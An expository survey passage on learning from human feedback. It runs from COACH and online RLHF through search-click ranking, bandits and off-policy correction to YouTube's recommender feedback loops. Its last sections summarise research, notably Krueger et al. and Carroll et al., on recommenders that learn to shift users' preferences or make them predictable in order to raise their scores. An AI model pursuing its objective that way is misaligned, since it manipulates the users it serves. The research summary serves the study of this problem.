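Developers want to reuse old feedback because giving it takes people's time. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks and taught agents simple tasks in Minecraft in 10 to 15 minutes. Their agent stored feedback and learned from it repeatedly, even after its policy had changed. To correct for the change, they multiplied each stored piece of feedback by the current policy's probability of taking the action, divided by the probability when the agent took it. If an action's probability has risen from 20% to 60%, the feedback on it counts three times as much.

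This corrects for how often the agent takes the action but doesn't update the trainer's reward for it. A stored +5 for the middle action stays +5 even after the agent has moved on to the best action, although the same trainer would now give the middle action −5.

Comparisons do not go out of date in that way, but they can become less useful. Comparisons of an old model's answers may give a reward model little basis for scoring a better model's answers. Standard RLHF collects comparisons first and then trains on them, and recent experiments have measured how much this hurts the results.

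Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model in several ways. In the conventional version, the starting model wrote all the answers for comparison before any training. In the online version, the current model answered a batch of 64 prompts, and the team used the resulting choices to update both it and the reward model before the next batch. Their best online method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the conventional one with 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, they expect the advantage to grow to a factor of 1,000 with a million comparisons.

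Freshness accounts for only part of the gain. The best method also chose pairs of answers that its reward model was uncertain about, and each update included a small constant bonus for the answers the model had produced. Without this bonus, earlier online methods had collapsed after a number of batches.

A larger model with fixed preferences stood in for the human raters, so the experiment can't show whether people's standards shift as answers improve. Shifting standards also can't explain the gain, which must come from which answers the method compared and how it learned from them. The training signal resembles COACH's. It is the predicted probability that an answer beats another from the same model, minus one half, plus the small bonus. Apart from the bonus, an answer gets a positive signal only if it is better than the model's alternatives.

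Fresh answers are not always better training data than stored ones. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), Sun, Li and colleagues trained three models with DPO on either a stored collection of answers or answers the model had just written, with the same preference model judging both. On a standard test of how often a model's answers beat reference answers, Llama-3 gained 9.5 percentage points from fresh data and 3.1 from stored data, while Zephyr gained 5.6 from fresh data and 12.7 from stored. After that first round on stored data, however, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from fresh answers and only 3.0 from more of the stored ones. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, got slightly worse on fresh data.

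Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples, which its own answers may not provide, and later benefits from comparisons among high-quality answers. Zephyr's results fit this conclusion well, but Zephyr is only one of three models.

Another model's answers can be a poor substitute for a model's own, even when they are recent. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on preference data built from another model's answers, which improved it by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. Data built from its own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings.

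### Corrections in writing

Standard RLHF trains on which answer a rater chose and does not use the rater's advice on how to improve it, so it does not learn from the kind of hint that Sophie's players wanted to give. Chatbot users can give such a hint by typing "shorter, and leave out the apology", and the model will usually follow it in the next reply, but the hint guides only the current conversation.

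Professional translators give more detailed written feedback when they correct a machine's draft. A correction shows which words were wrong and what should replace them, so it gives guidance as well as a judgment. Companies have many such corrections, but most were made to drafts from systems they have since replaced. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues studied this problem at Amazon in *StalePO* (2026). The current model's translations were better overall than many of the translators' corrected versions, but the old corrections were still useful on a few points, such as following the company's preference for conversational Hindi over formal vocabulary.

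This is the three-action example in practice. The old system's draft is the worst, the translator's correction is better, and the current model's own translation is usually the best. Encouraging the correction made sense when the old draft was the standard, but a method that still treats the correction as a target may make the new model worse.

DPO is designed only to widen the gap in probability between the correction and the draft, and may do so by making the correction more likely. StalePO is designed to make both less likely, with a larger drop for the draft. It also penalises the model if its own original translation becomes less likely, and limits how far the probabilities can shift at each word. Dhaipule and colleagues took the method of lowering both probabilities from a recent variant of DPO. This method serves the same purpose as the −5 in COACH, so it counts as a rediscovery by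 the standard used here.

The researchers trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 24,000 old corrections of English-to-Hindi translations and had another AI model judge the results on seven aspects of quality. DPO barely changed the share of passages that passed all seven checks (−0.4 points), while StalePO raised it by 14.9 points according to the AI judge and 13.8 according to professional translators. With unfiltered English-to-Turkish corrections, the gain was 4.6 points. Most of the improvement in Hindi was in style and fluency, for which the researchers had selected the corrections. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points according to the AI judge and 3.5 according to the translators, so the model still lost some of what it already did better than the old corrections.

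## Search clicks and Yahoo's front page, learning from choices people make anyway (2002–2017)

People who search the web give feedback when they click on a result, without the extra work that translators do to correct a draft or callers do to rate a phone service. By 2002 the major search engines were receiving millions of queries a day, so search engineers had far more data than the builders of robots or dialogue systems, but they had to work out what a click meant.

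### What a click compares

In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University concluded that users look at the first ten or so results and click on the most promising ones, however good or bad they are. A click therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a page is good. He based this on an earlier experiment that had run three ranking methods on one search engine. People who looked at the results thought the methods differed substantially in quality, but users of all three clicked, on average, at about the sixth position.

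He therefore treated a click as a comparison. Suppose someone searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. If they read from the top, they saw result 2 and skipped it before clicking on 3. So they probably prefer 3 to 2, and 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on result 1 gives no comparison, because no result is above it.

To learn from such pairs, Joachims gave each page a score, a weighted sum of features such as how well its title matched the query and whether Google ranked it in the top ten. His algorithm, the Ranking SVM, tries to put the clicked page at least one point above the skipped one:

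penalty = max(0, 1 − (score_clicked − score_skipped))

If the clicked page scores 2 and the skipped page 1.5, the penalty is 0.5. If the scores are 1 and 2, the penalty is 2. The system is trained to keep both the total penalty and the weights small. It then sorts the results of a new query by score. Reward models in RLHF are trained with a smoother penalty that also depends only on the difference between two scores.

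Joachims tested this on about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund. They used Striver, a search engine he had built that pooled the results of Google and four competitors. After 260 queries with at least one click, he trained a ranking and compared it with Google's by a method now known as interleaving. Striver merged the two rankings into one list so that, however far down a user read, the list included the same number of top results from each, give or take one. Users couldn't tell which ranking a result came from, so the ranking whose results they clicked more often was judged better.

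Users clicked more on the learned ranking's results for 29 of the 88 queries and more on Google's for 13. The rest were ties or had no clicks. The difference was statistically significant, but Striver could draw on Google's results and served a small group who often searched for scientific papers. The experiment shows that a few hundred queries are enough to adapt a ranking to one group of people.

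### Following people's eyes

Joachims had assumed that people read search results from the top. He and colleagues tested this with an eye-tracker in a study first published in 2005. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) has the fuller account.

Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. In the first phase, the team got usable eye movements from 29 students. In the second phase, with 16 students, some saw Google's normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw all ten in reverse order. None of them suspected manipulation. Other people then judged how promising each result looked from its abstract (its title, web address and short extract).

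Students mostly read downwards, and looked much less at results they had to scroll to reach. This creates position bias, because people rarely click on results they haven't seen. But the students looked at the first two results about equally often and still clicked far more on the first. The first result might have been better, so the team grouped the clicks by which of the two results the judges preferred.

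| Order shown | Judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First result | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second result | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First result | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second result | 10 | 7 |

The second result did better when the judges preferred it, so relevance mattered, but the first still got more clicks. Joachims, Granka and colleagues call this trust bias because they suspect that students relied on Google to put the best result first. The experiment is stronger evidence that order affects clicks than it is for this explanation.

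Clicks also depended on the quality of the other results. When the results were in reverse order, students clicked further down the list, at position 4.03 on average instead of 2.66, and chose results that the judges ranked lower. A click is therefore weaker evidence of a page's relevance when the other results are poor.

Comparing a clicked result with those skipped above it avoids much of this trouble, because it uses only results the person probably saw and only cases where they overrode the search engine's order. In the first phase, these comparisons agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Comparing clicks this way was therefore nearly as reliable as asking someone, at least for students who knew Google well.

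### Dueling bandits

Interleaving shows which of two rankings people prefer, but an engineer can vary a ranking in many ways, and every test of a bad one wastes users' time. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, asked how to find a good ranking while showing users few bad ones. In an ordinary bandit problem the learner sees the reward of the option it chooses, whereas in a dueling bandit problem it picks two options and sees only which one won.

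Let w and w′ be two rankings, each defined by its list of weights. The probability that w wins is

P(w beats w′) = 1/2 + ε(w, w′)

so ε is 0 when users are evenly split and 0.2 when 70% prefer w. Yue and Joachims assume that each ranking has a hidden value and that ε depends on the difference between the two values. With the usual choice of curve, this is the Bradley–Terry model. They measure the cost of learning by regret, which compares both options shown with the best possible one, w*:

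regret = sum over all queries of ε(w*, w) + ε(w*, w′)

If 70% of users would prefer the best ranking to w and 60% would prefer it to w′, the query adds 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Take the current weights w and choose a random direction in which to change them.
2. Make a second ranking, w′, by moving a fixed distance in that direction.
3. Interleave the two rankings for the next query and see which one wins.
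4. If w′ wins, move w a smaller distance in the same direction. Otherwise keep w.

Most single comparisons provide little information, because the two rankings are similar and users are inconsistent. But a step in a good direction wins slightly more often, so the weights drift towards better rankings. Yue and Joachims proved that, under their assumptions, total regret over T queries grows no faster than T^(3/4). The guaranteed average per query shrinks as T^(−1/4), halving whenever the number of queries grows sixteenfold. That is slow, and they tested the algorithm only on simulated users. On some artificial problems, it did better than a version of an older method that received the exact winning probabilities, even though it saw only the winner. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, studied the version with a fixed list of options.

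### Yahoo's bonus for uncertainty

Yahoo's front page had a different problem. Its most prominent panel featured one news story, which the software picked from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. New stories had no record of clicks, and many visitors had no history either. If the software always featured the story with the best record, it would never collect the clicks needed to tell whether a newer one was better.

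Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated each visit as a contextual bandit problem. The visitor was the context, the story was the choice, and the reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm, LinUCB, features the story a with the highest value of

x·θ_a + α × √(xᵀ A_a⁻¹ x)

The first part is the estimated chance of a click. The list x describes the visitor in six numbers. Five measure how closely the visitor resembles each of five groups of readers, and the sixth is always 1. The weights θ_a, fitted to earlier visits, show how much each group likes the story. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when few similar visitors have seen the story. The matrix A_a summarizes which kinds of visitor have already seen it, and the constant α sets how much the bonus counts.

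If x contained only the constant 1, the bonus for a story with n views would be α / √(n + 1). Suppose α is 0.1. Story A has an estimated click rate of 5% after 399 views, so its bonus is 0.1 / 20 = 0.005 and its total is 0.055. Story B has an estimated rate of 4% after 24 views, so its bonus is 0.1 / 5 = 0.02 and its total is 0.06. LinUCB features B. If B's rate is still 4% after 99 views, its total falls to 0.05 and LinUCB features A instead.

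The simpler alternative, ε-greedy, features a random story on a small share of visits and the story with the highest estimated click rate on the rest. Li and colleagues compared the methods on about 36 million visits from one week of May 2009. In their design, each method learns from part of the traffic, and the site uses its estimates to pick the story most likely to be clicked for the remaining visitors. The table gives click rates for those remaining visitors, as multiples of the rate for stories chosen at random.

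| Method | All data | 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, same for every visitor | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| Uncertainty bonus, same for every visitor | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy, personalised | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB (bonus and personalised) | 1.795 | 1.382 |

LinUCB's 1.795 is 12.5% above the first row, the gain Li and colleagues report in their summary. Almost all of that gain came from personalisation, since the bonus alone gained nothing when data was plentiful. With 1% of the data, the bonus mattered more than personalisation. A second version of LinUCB, which applied what it learned about one story to others, scored highest there, at 1.482. Clever exploration helps most when there are many options and little feedback on each, as is the case for a language model.

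### Fair tests on old data

Li and colleagues obtained these figures without showing LinUCB's choices to anyone. This is normally hard because a log only records whether visitors clicked the stories they were shown. The log also reflects how the old system chose those stories. If Yahoo had shown a football story mainly to football fans, its click rate in the log would overstate how often other visitors would click it.

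Yahoo solved both problems by picking stories at random for a small share of visitors. To test a new algorithm, the team replayed those visits in order.

1. The algorithm sees the visitor's description and picks a story.
2. If the log shows that the visitor happened to get that story, the visit counts, and the algorithm learns whether the visitor clicked.
3. If the visitor got a different story, the test skips the visit.

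Because chance decided which visits counted, those visits are a fair sample of what would have happened if the algorithm had run live. Li, Chu and colleagues tested this in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) by replaying a policy that Yahoo was using for other visitors over the same ten days in November 2009. The predicted daily click rates came very close to the actual ones.

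This method had serious drawbacks. The pool held about 20 stories, so the replay skipped 19 visits out of 20, and visitors in the random group got stories picked at random rather than chosen for them.

A site can use more of its data, and do without equal chances, if it records the probability of each choice. The inverse-propensity estimate of a new policy's average reward is

estimate = average of ( reward × new probability / logged probability )

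Suppose a site showed story A on 80% of 1,000 visits and story B on the other 20%. A got 40 clicks from its 800 visits, and B got 20 from 200. An engineer wants to estimate the click rate of a policy that shows A 25% of the time and B 75%. Each click on A counts 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.3125 times, and each click on B counts 0.75 / 0.2 = 3.75 times. The new policy's estimated click rate is (40 × 0.3125 + 20 × 3.75) / 1,000 = 8.75%, compared with 6% for the old policy.

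The method works only if the old policy had some chance of doing everything the new one might do, since no weight can make up for a story that nobody saw. Those chances must also not be too small. If the site had shown B on one visit in 1,000, a single click on it would count 750 times, and the estimate would depend heavily on whether that click happened. Engineers often cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

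### Correcting clicks for position

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, which they presented at a conference in 2017, used the same idea to correct for position bias. Comparing clicked with skipped results had turned out to have a flaw of its own. The clicked page always stood below the skipped one, so every comparison contradicts the order shown, and a system trained on nothing else tends to turn the list upside down. (In 2002 Joachims had avoided this by adding comparisons with random pages.)

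Their new method divides each click by the probability that the user looked at that position. If people look at the tenth result an eighth as often as the first, a click on the tenth counts eight times as much. To estimate these probabilities on a search engine for scientific articles, they spent a week swapping the top result with one at a random position among the first 21. Because the same result appeared at different positions, the drop in its click rate measured the effect of position alone. The lowest positions got about 12% as much attention as the first.

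They then trained one ranking on three weeks of clicks with this correction and another without it, and compared them by interleaving. The corrected ranking won on 95 queries and lost on 60, with 102 ties. It also beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking, by 87 to 48. In simulations, the corrected ranking approached the quality of one trained on complete relevance judgments as clicks accumulated. Extra clicks barely improved the uncorrected ranking, because they all had the same bias. With little data, however, the uncorrected method did better, because a few heavily weighted clicks could skew the corrected one.

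This model accounts for whether people look at a result, but not for the trust bias that eye-tracking had revealed among results they did look at. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel note that the model could include this bias if the chance of a click on a result people have looked at also depended on its position.

### Long answers and first answers

Raters in RLHF are asked to compare the answers they are shown, so they should avoid the position bias that comes from not looking at some of the options. But presentation still affects their choices. Both people and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers and answers with headings, lists and bold type, even when the content is no better. AI models that judge pairs of answers also often favour one position, commonly the first. RLHF researchers seem to have rediscovered presentation bias by studying their own data.

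Position bias is easier to deal with when comparing two answers than in search, where shuffling the results makes them worse for users. A developer can show each answer first half the time, or ask an AI judge twice with the order reversed and discard verdicts that change.

Length and style are harder. The swap experiment worked because the same page could appear at any position, but nobody can make an answer twice as long and leave everything else unchanged. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, began in 2024 to publish rankings that adjust for this statistically. In simplified form, it adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

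P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + b × (style_A − style_B))))

The style term measures length and formatting, and its weight, b, is estimated from the votes. If two models are equally good, b is 0.5 and A's style score is one unit higher, A wins 62% of the votes. The ordinary formula would give A a higher score r, while this one attributes the difference to style. But sometimes an answer is longer because it includes a warning the reader needs. If good models tend to write longer answers for reasons like this, their adjusted scores will leave out some of the real difference in quality.

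A biased ranking also does less damage than a biased reward model, because a search engine can only reorder existing pages, while a language model generates new text. If raters slightly prefer longer answers, the reward model can learn to overvalue length. Training can then make every answer longer, because it keeps adjusting the policy to raise its score.

### Dueling bandits as a theory of RLHF

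Dueling bandits had a documented influence on the theory of RLHF, though only after the practice had taken shape. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse InstructGPT's recipe as a contextual bandit in which the learner sees only comparisons. They cite Yue and Joachims, and their analysis starts from a bound on the reward model's errors that draws on later work on dueling bandits.

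The search and news algorithms could always try an option again, while standard RLHF fits its reward model to a fixed set of comparisons. This changes how to handle uncertainty. In the earlier example of two Yahoo stories, LinUCB adds the uncertainty to each estimate and picks story B, because any mistake will soon show up. If the site had to choose one story permanently, a cautious engineer would subtract the uncertainty instead, getting 0.045 for A and 0.02 for B, and pick A.

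Zhu and colleagues prove that subtracting is right for a fixed dataset. They construct cases in which a policy that simply picks the answer with the highest learned reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains. If some kind of answer hardly ever appears in it, that answer's score can be much too high by chance, and the policy will choose it. A pessimistic version, which marks down answers unlike those in the data, has a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to

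√( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features the reward depends on, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Four times as many comparisons halve the shortfall, provided the data covers the good answers well enough.

They suggest that a penalty during policy training, such as InstructGPT's KL penalty, can provide this pessimism. The KL penalty is only a rough way to do this, because it discourages any answer the starting model would rarely write, whether or not the answer's reward score is uncertain. The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model of 2025 follows the theory more closely by penalising uncertain scores directly.

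InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers at a time, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six pairs. Zhu and colleagues also show that this method works, but that fitting the whole ranking at once gives more precise estimates from the same data.

Their proofs assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to rankings. If raters prefer long answers, then long answers count as better under these assumptions, so pessimism does not correct for this preference.

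Bandit algorithms also choose what to ask next, which standard RLHF still doesn't do. The online method that Asghari and colleagues tested in 2026 comes close to a dueling bandit, because it selects which of the current model's answers to compare and learns from the winner.

### The missing probabilities

Preference datasets usually list a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice. They rarely include the probability that the model would produce each answer, and outsiders often can't calculate it later because the model is private or its developer has withdrawn it. This part of RLHF has therefore lost the practice that made Yahoo's tests fair, which was recording the probability of every choice.

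Recording each answer's probability would help less with language models than it did at Yahoo. A replay can use a visit only if the new policy picks the same option as the old one, which happened on one visit in 20 there. Two language models will almost never write the same 200-word answer. Inverse-propensity weights don't require an exact match, but the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so small differences multiply. If a new model gives each of 200 tokens a probability just 5% higher than the old one did, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. With weights this uneven, a handful of answers would dominate the estimate.

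The ratio of new to old probability appears in the third step of RLHF. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used, generates a batch of answers, records their probabilities and makes several updates from them. It weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the batch was generated, and limits the effect of large changes, much as search engineers limit their weights. This works because the answers are recent and the model has changed little. But the ratio came to PPO from earlier reinforcement learning, and it corrects only for changes in the model being trained. The scores still come from the reward model, so they reflect any preference its raters had for or against long answers.

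## YouTube and the feedback loops of large recommenders (2012–2020)

Yahoo's software picked one story from a pool of about 20 and counted a click as a success. YouTube's recommender picks from billions of videos and, according to Brookings, an American think tank, accounts for around 70% of the site's views. YouTube has changed its definition of success several times, because each signal it relied on also rewarded videos that viewers did not value.

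### From clicks to watch time to surveys

At first YouTube favoured videos that attracted clicks. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, illustrated the problem in a 2021 YouTube post with the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The viewer clicks on a video that seems to show them, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommended video is another fan talking. The system counts each of these clicks as a success, even though the viewer has not yet found the match.

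On 15 March 2012, according to Business Insider, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor instead. Views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube told video makers that year that people who watched more were happier with what they had found, and that longer viewing would bring in more revenue. The new target counted time spent on the recommended video and on the videos watched afterwards, so a recommendation could score higher by prolonging the visit.

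*Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, a 2016 paper by Covington, Adams and Sargin, describes how YouTube's system predicted watch time. According to a 2016 summary of the paper, the model learned from videos that viewers had and had not clicked, with each click weighted by the time watched. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for five minutes each. The video's score is the 100 minutes watched divided by the 980 showings without a click, or about 0.10. A misleading video shown 1,000 times might get three times as many clicks, but if those 60 viewers watch for only half a minute each, it scores 30 / 940, or about 0.03.

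Watch time had a different problem because it included time that viewers didn't value. Goodrow admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people don't answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings they would have given, and checks it against answers kept out of its training data. Like PARADISE, the formula that predicted telephone callers' satisfaction, this model is an early relative of RLHF's reward model.

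Satisfaction was not enough either, because some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For such topics, YouTube pays evaluators to judge videos by published guidelines and trains another model to imitate their judgments. Since 2019 it has also demoted videos that come close to breaking its rules. Goodrow reports that this cut by 70% the time Americans spent watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers did not subscribe to. That figure is YouTube's own, and the company has not always disclosed its targets. When Fortune (2019) reported on its new quality measures, YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

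Viewers can also object to a recommendation directly by clicking "Not interested", but 44% of the 300 American users surveyed for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) were unaware of the button.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Kumthekar and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube combines these signals. For each video, the system predicts engagement (clicks and viewing time) and satisfaction (likes, ratings and dismissals), then multiplies the weighted predictions into one score. Engineers set the weights by hand, deciding how much a like was worth in viewing time, whereas PARADISE had fitted its weights to callers' survey answers. In a live test, a network with specialised parts for different predictions raised engagement by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07% over a smaller standard network. A standard network of the same size as the new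 one gained only 0.1% and 1.89%.

### Learning from an older recommender's logs

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) treated YouTube's recommendations as a reinforcement learning problem. The state was a summary of the viewer's history, and the action was a choice among millions of videos. The reward depended on what the viewer did over the next 4 to 10 hours, and a video the viewer didn't click received zero reward. The algorithm, REINFORCE, raises the probability of recommending each video again in proportion to the reward that followed.

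REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained chose the videos in its data, but YouTube's logs came from older versions of the policy and from other recommenders on the site. A system that ignores this partly copies their choices. Chen and colleagues simulated ten videos with rewards from 1 to 10 and an old recommender that showed the worst video ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new policy showed each video in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old recommender had shown it. The videos with rewards of 5 and 6 each got 14% of showings, and the best got less than 5%. When they weighted each reward by the new policy's probability of showing the video divided by the old one's, as in the Yahoo example, the system learned to pick the best video every time.

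YouTube had no record of the old probabilities, because many recommenders had contributed to the logs and some always made the same choice. The team therefore used the logs to train part of the network to estimate how likely the mixture of old systems was to show each video. They also capped the weights at about 20. Raising the cap to about 150 reduced viewing time by 0.52%, probably because the policy learned too much from a few lucky recommendations.

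The weights correct only for the current choice, although the reward also depends on later ones. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction over several steps by multiplying the steps' ratios together. This correction is more exact, but each added step makes the weights more uneven.

A second correction allows for the fact that YouTube shows a whole page of videos. If the system draws K videos from its policy, one with probability π appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. With K = 16, a video with a probability of 10% already appears on 81% of pages, so there is little to gain from making it likelier. Chen and colleagues multiply each update by

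λ = K × (1 − π)^(K−1)

For K = 16, λ is 15.8 when π is 0.1%, 3.3 when π is 10%, and 0.08 when π is 30%. Training therefore raises a good video's probability strongly while that probability is low and almost stops raising it once the video is likely to appear, which leaves room for others. In a simulation with two places to fill, one video had a reward of 10, another had 9 and the other eight had 1. The ordinary correction gave nearly all the probability to the best video. The new correction split most of it between the best two, roughly 60 to 40 according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The method assumes that a viewer responds to at most one video per page and that a video's value doesn't depend on the others shown, so it doesn't reward variety itself.

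The team then tested each change on YouTube.

| Change | Compared with | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose partly at random, and train on the results | Always showing the likeliest videos | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Correct for older policies | No correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Also correct for showing a page | Correction for older policies only | +0.85% | −0.16% |

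Each successful change became part of the system before the next test, so these gains cannot be added together. The correction for older policies had a larger effect on what the system recommended, nearly tripling the share of recommendations from outside the old system's favourites.

Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying YouTube more. But watching more videos in about the same time is weak evidence of enjoyment, and in 2012 YouTube had stopped treating view counts as a measure of value.

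### How a recommender narrows what it shows

A recommender that trains on its own logs without a correction can also narrow its choices. Suppose a viewer watches an average of 10 minutes of each cooking video and 9 minutes of each chess video. The system starts by showing equal numbers of both, then repeatedly sets each topic's share in proportion to its previous share multiplied by its reward, the average minutes watched. Cooking's share rises to 10/19, or 53%, after one round, and each further round multiplies the ratio of cooking to chess by 10/9. Cooking reaches 74% after 10 rounds and 96% after 30, although the viewer's tastes have not changed.

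Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied this kind of loop by simulating 100 users with fixed preferences. New items arrived in every round, and each user picked one based on its place in the list and a good but imperfect idea of how much they would enjoy it. Some recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, while others trained after 10 rounds and retrained every round after that, on data that their own recommendations had shaped.

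Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people each watch 20 videos and have 10 in common, the result is 10/30, or 0.33. The researchers compared this with the same pair's result under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes should watch some of the same things.

Training the recommender once made users slightly too similar for a while. Repeated training made them increasingly similar without a matching increase in how much they enjoyed their choices. In general, the users whose behaviour converged most enjoyed their choices least. This happened with every method except random recommendation. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduced a simulation tool, rebuilt the experiment from its published description and found the same pattern over 400 runs of each recommender. A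 programming error is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the replication used the same assumptions about how people choose.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated a user whose interests could also change. The user had a level of interest in each of 100 items and saw five at a time. Clicking or not clicking an item raised or lowered the user's interest in it by a small amount that was fixed for each item. For many items, a click increased interest and made another click more likely. Within 5,000 steps, every recommender except the random one had narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most strongly, and the user's strongest interests had narrowed too.

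A recommender that was always given the user's current interests pushed those interests to extremes faster than two bandit algorithms that had to learn them from clicks. A little random noise also sped up the process by helping the system find the most strongly reinforced items, while a lot of noise slowed it down. The best remedies were to keep exploring and to add new items at a steady rate.

YouTube constantly adds new videos, but viewers still say in surveys that they see the same recommendation too often, according to Beaupré, a YouTube director cited by PPC Land.

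### Misreading preferences and changing them

The two simulations support different criticisms. In Chaney's simulation, users have fixed tastes, and the recommender misestimates them because its own choices have distorted the data. Better statistics can help. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data made users both less alike and better off. In Jiang's simulation, the recommender changes what the user wants, and estimating current interests accurately does not prevent this.

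A recommender can also get more clicks by changing the user's interests. One of Jiang's recommenders ignored the user's current interests and picked the items for which clicks increased interest fastest. It collected the most clicks in the long run and distorted the user's interests more than any of the others.

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its predictions, or it can make its users more predictable, for example by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning system would find the second strategy. A system that learns only from immediate results normally can't, because the benefit comes later. They say the incentive is then present but hidden.

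"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" (2020) used a simple prediction task to show how a system can learn to make its own future predictions easier. The system guesses two random numbers, each averaging zero, so its best guess for both is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. With ordinary training, the system still learned to guess 0. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Copies that had made their future predictions easier scored better and survived, so population-based training often favoured the unwanted strategy.

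In a simulated news recommender, population-based training also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers designed the simulation so that recommendations would change interests, which means the result is evidence about training methods, not about how easily real readers change. They tried to prevent the drift by rotating systems between separate groups of users, so that no system could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tasks but not in the news simulation.

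In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues measured how much a recommender could gain by shifting users' preferences, and how much it would lose if this were prevented. They trained one recommender to maximise simulated users' engagement over time, and a second with the same goal but a penalty for shifting preferences. They then scored both sets of recommendations against three versions of the users' preferences.

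| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised recommender looks better when judged only by whether users like what they are getting now, but its recommendations had no value by users' original preferences. The results were similar when the recommenders trained on a learned model of how users change, which matters because no company knows the true rule for those changes. However, the penalty requires deciding which changes are acceptable, and users' preferences after random recommendations are only one possible baseline.

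### Evidence from real users

The best evidence of misreading comes from Twitter. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues report a February 2023 audit with 806 users. They collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest for each person and the ten latest from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about every tweet. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones, and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 38%. The political tweets the algorithm selected also made readers feel worse about their opponents.

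Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but not its political ones. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility, though it may also have shown people fewer tweets from the other political side. The audit is direct evidence that engagement and stated preference can diverge. It measured reactions to individual tweets, so it can't show whether seeing such tweets for months changes anyone's views.

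Longer experiments have mostly found small effects on attitudes, or none. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. They switched some users to a chronological feed for three months and left the rest with the usual algorithm. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not differ significantly from the others'.

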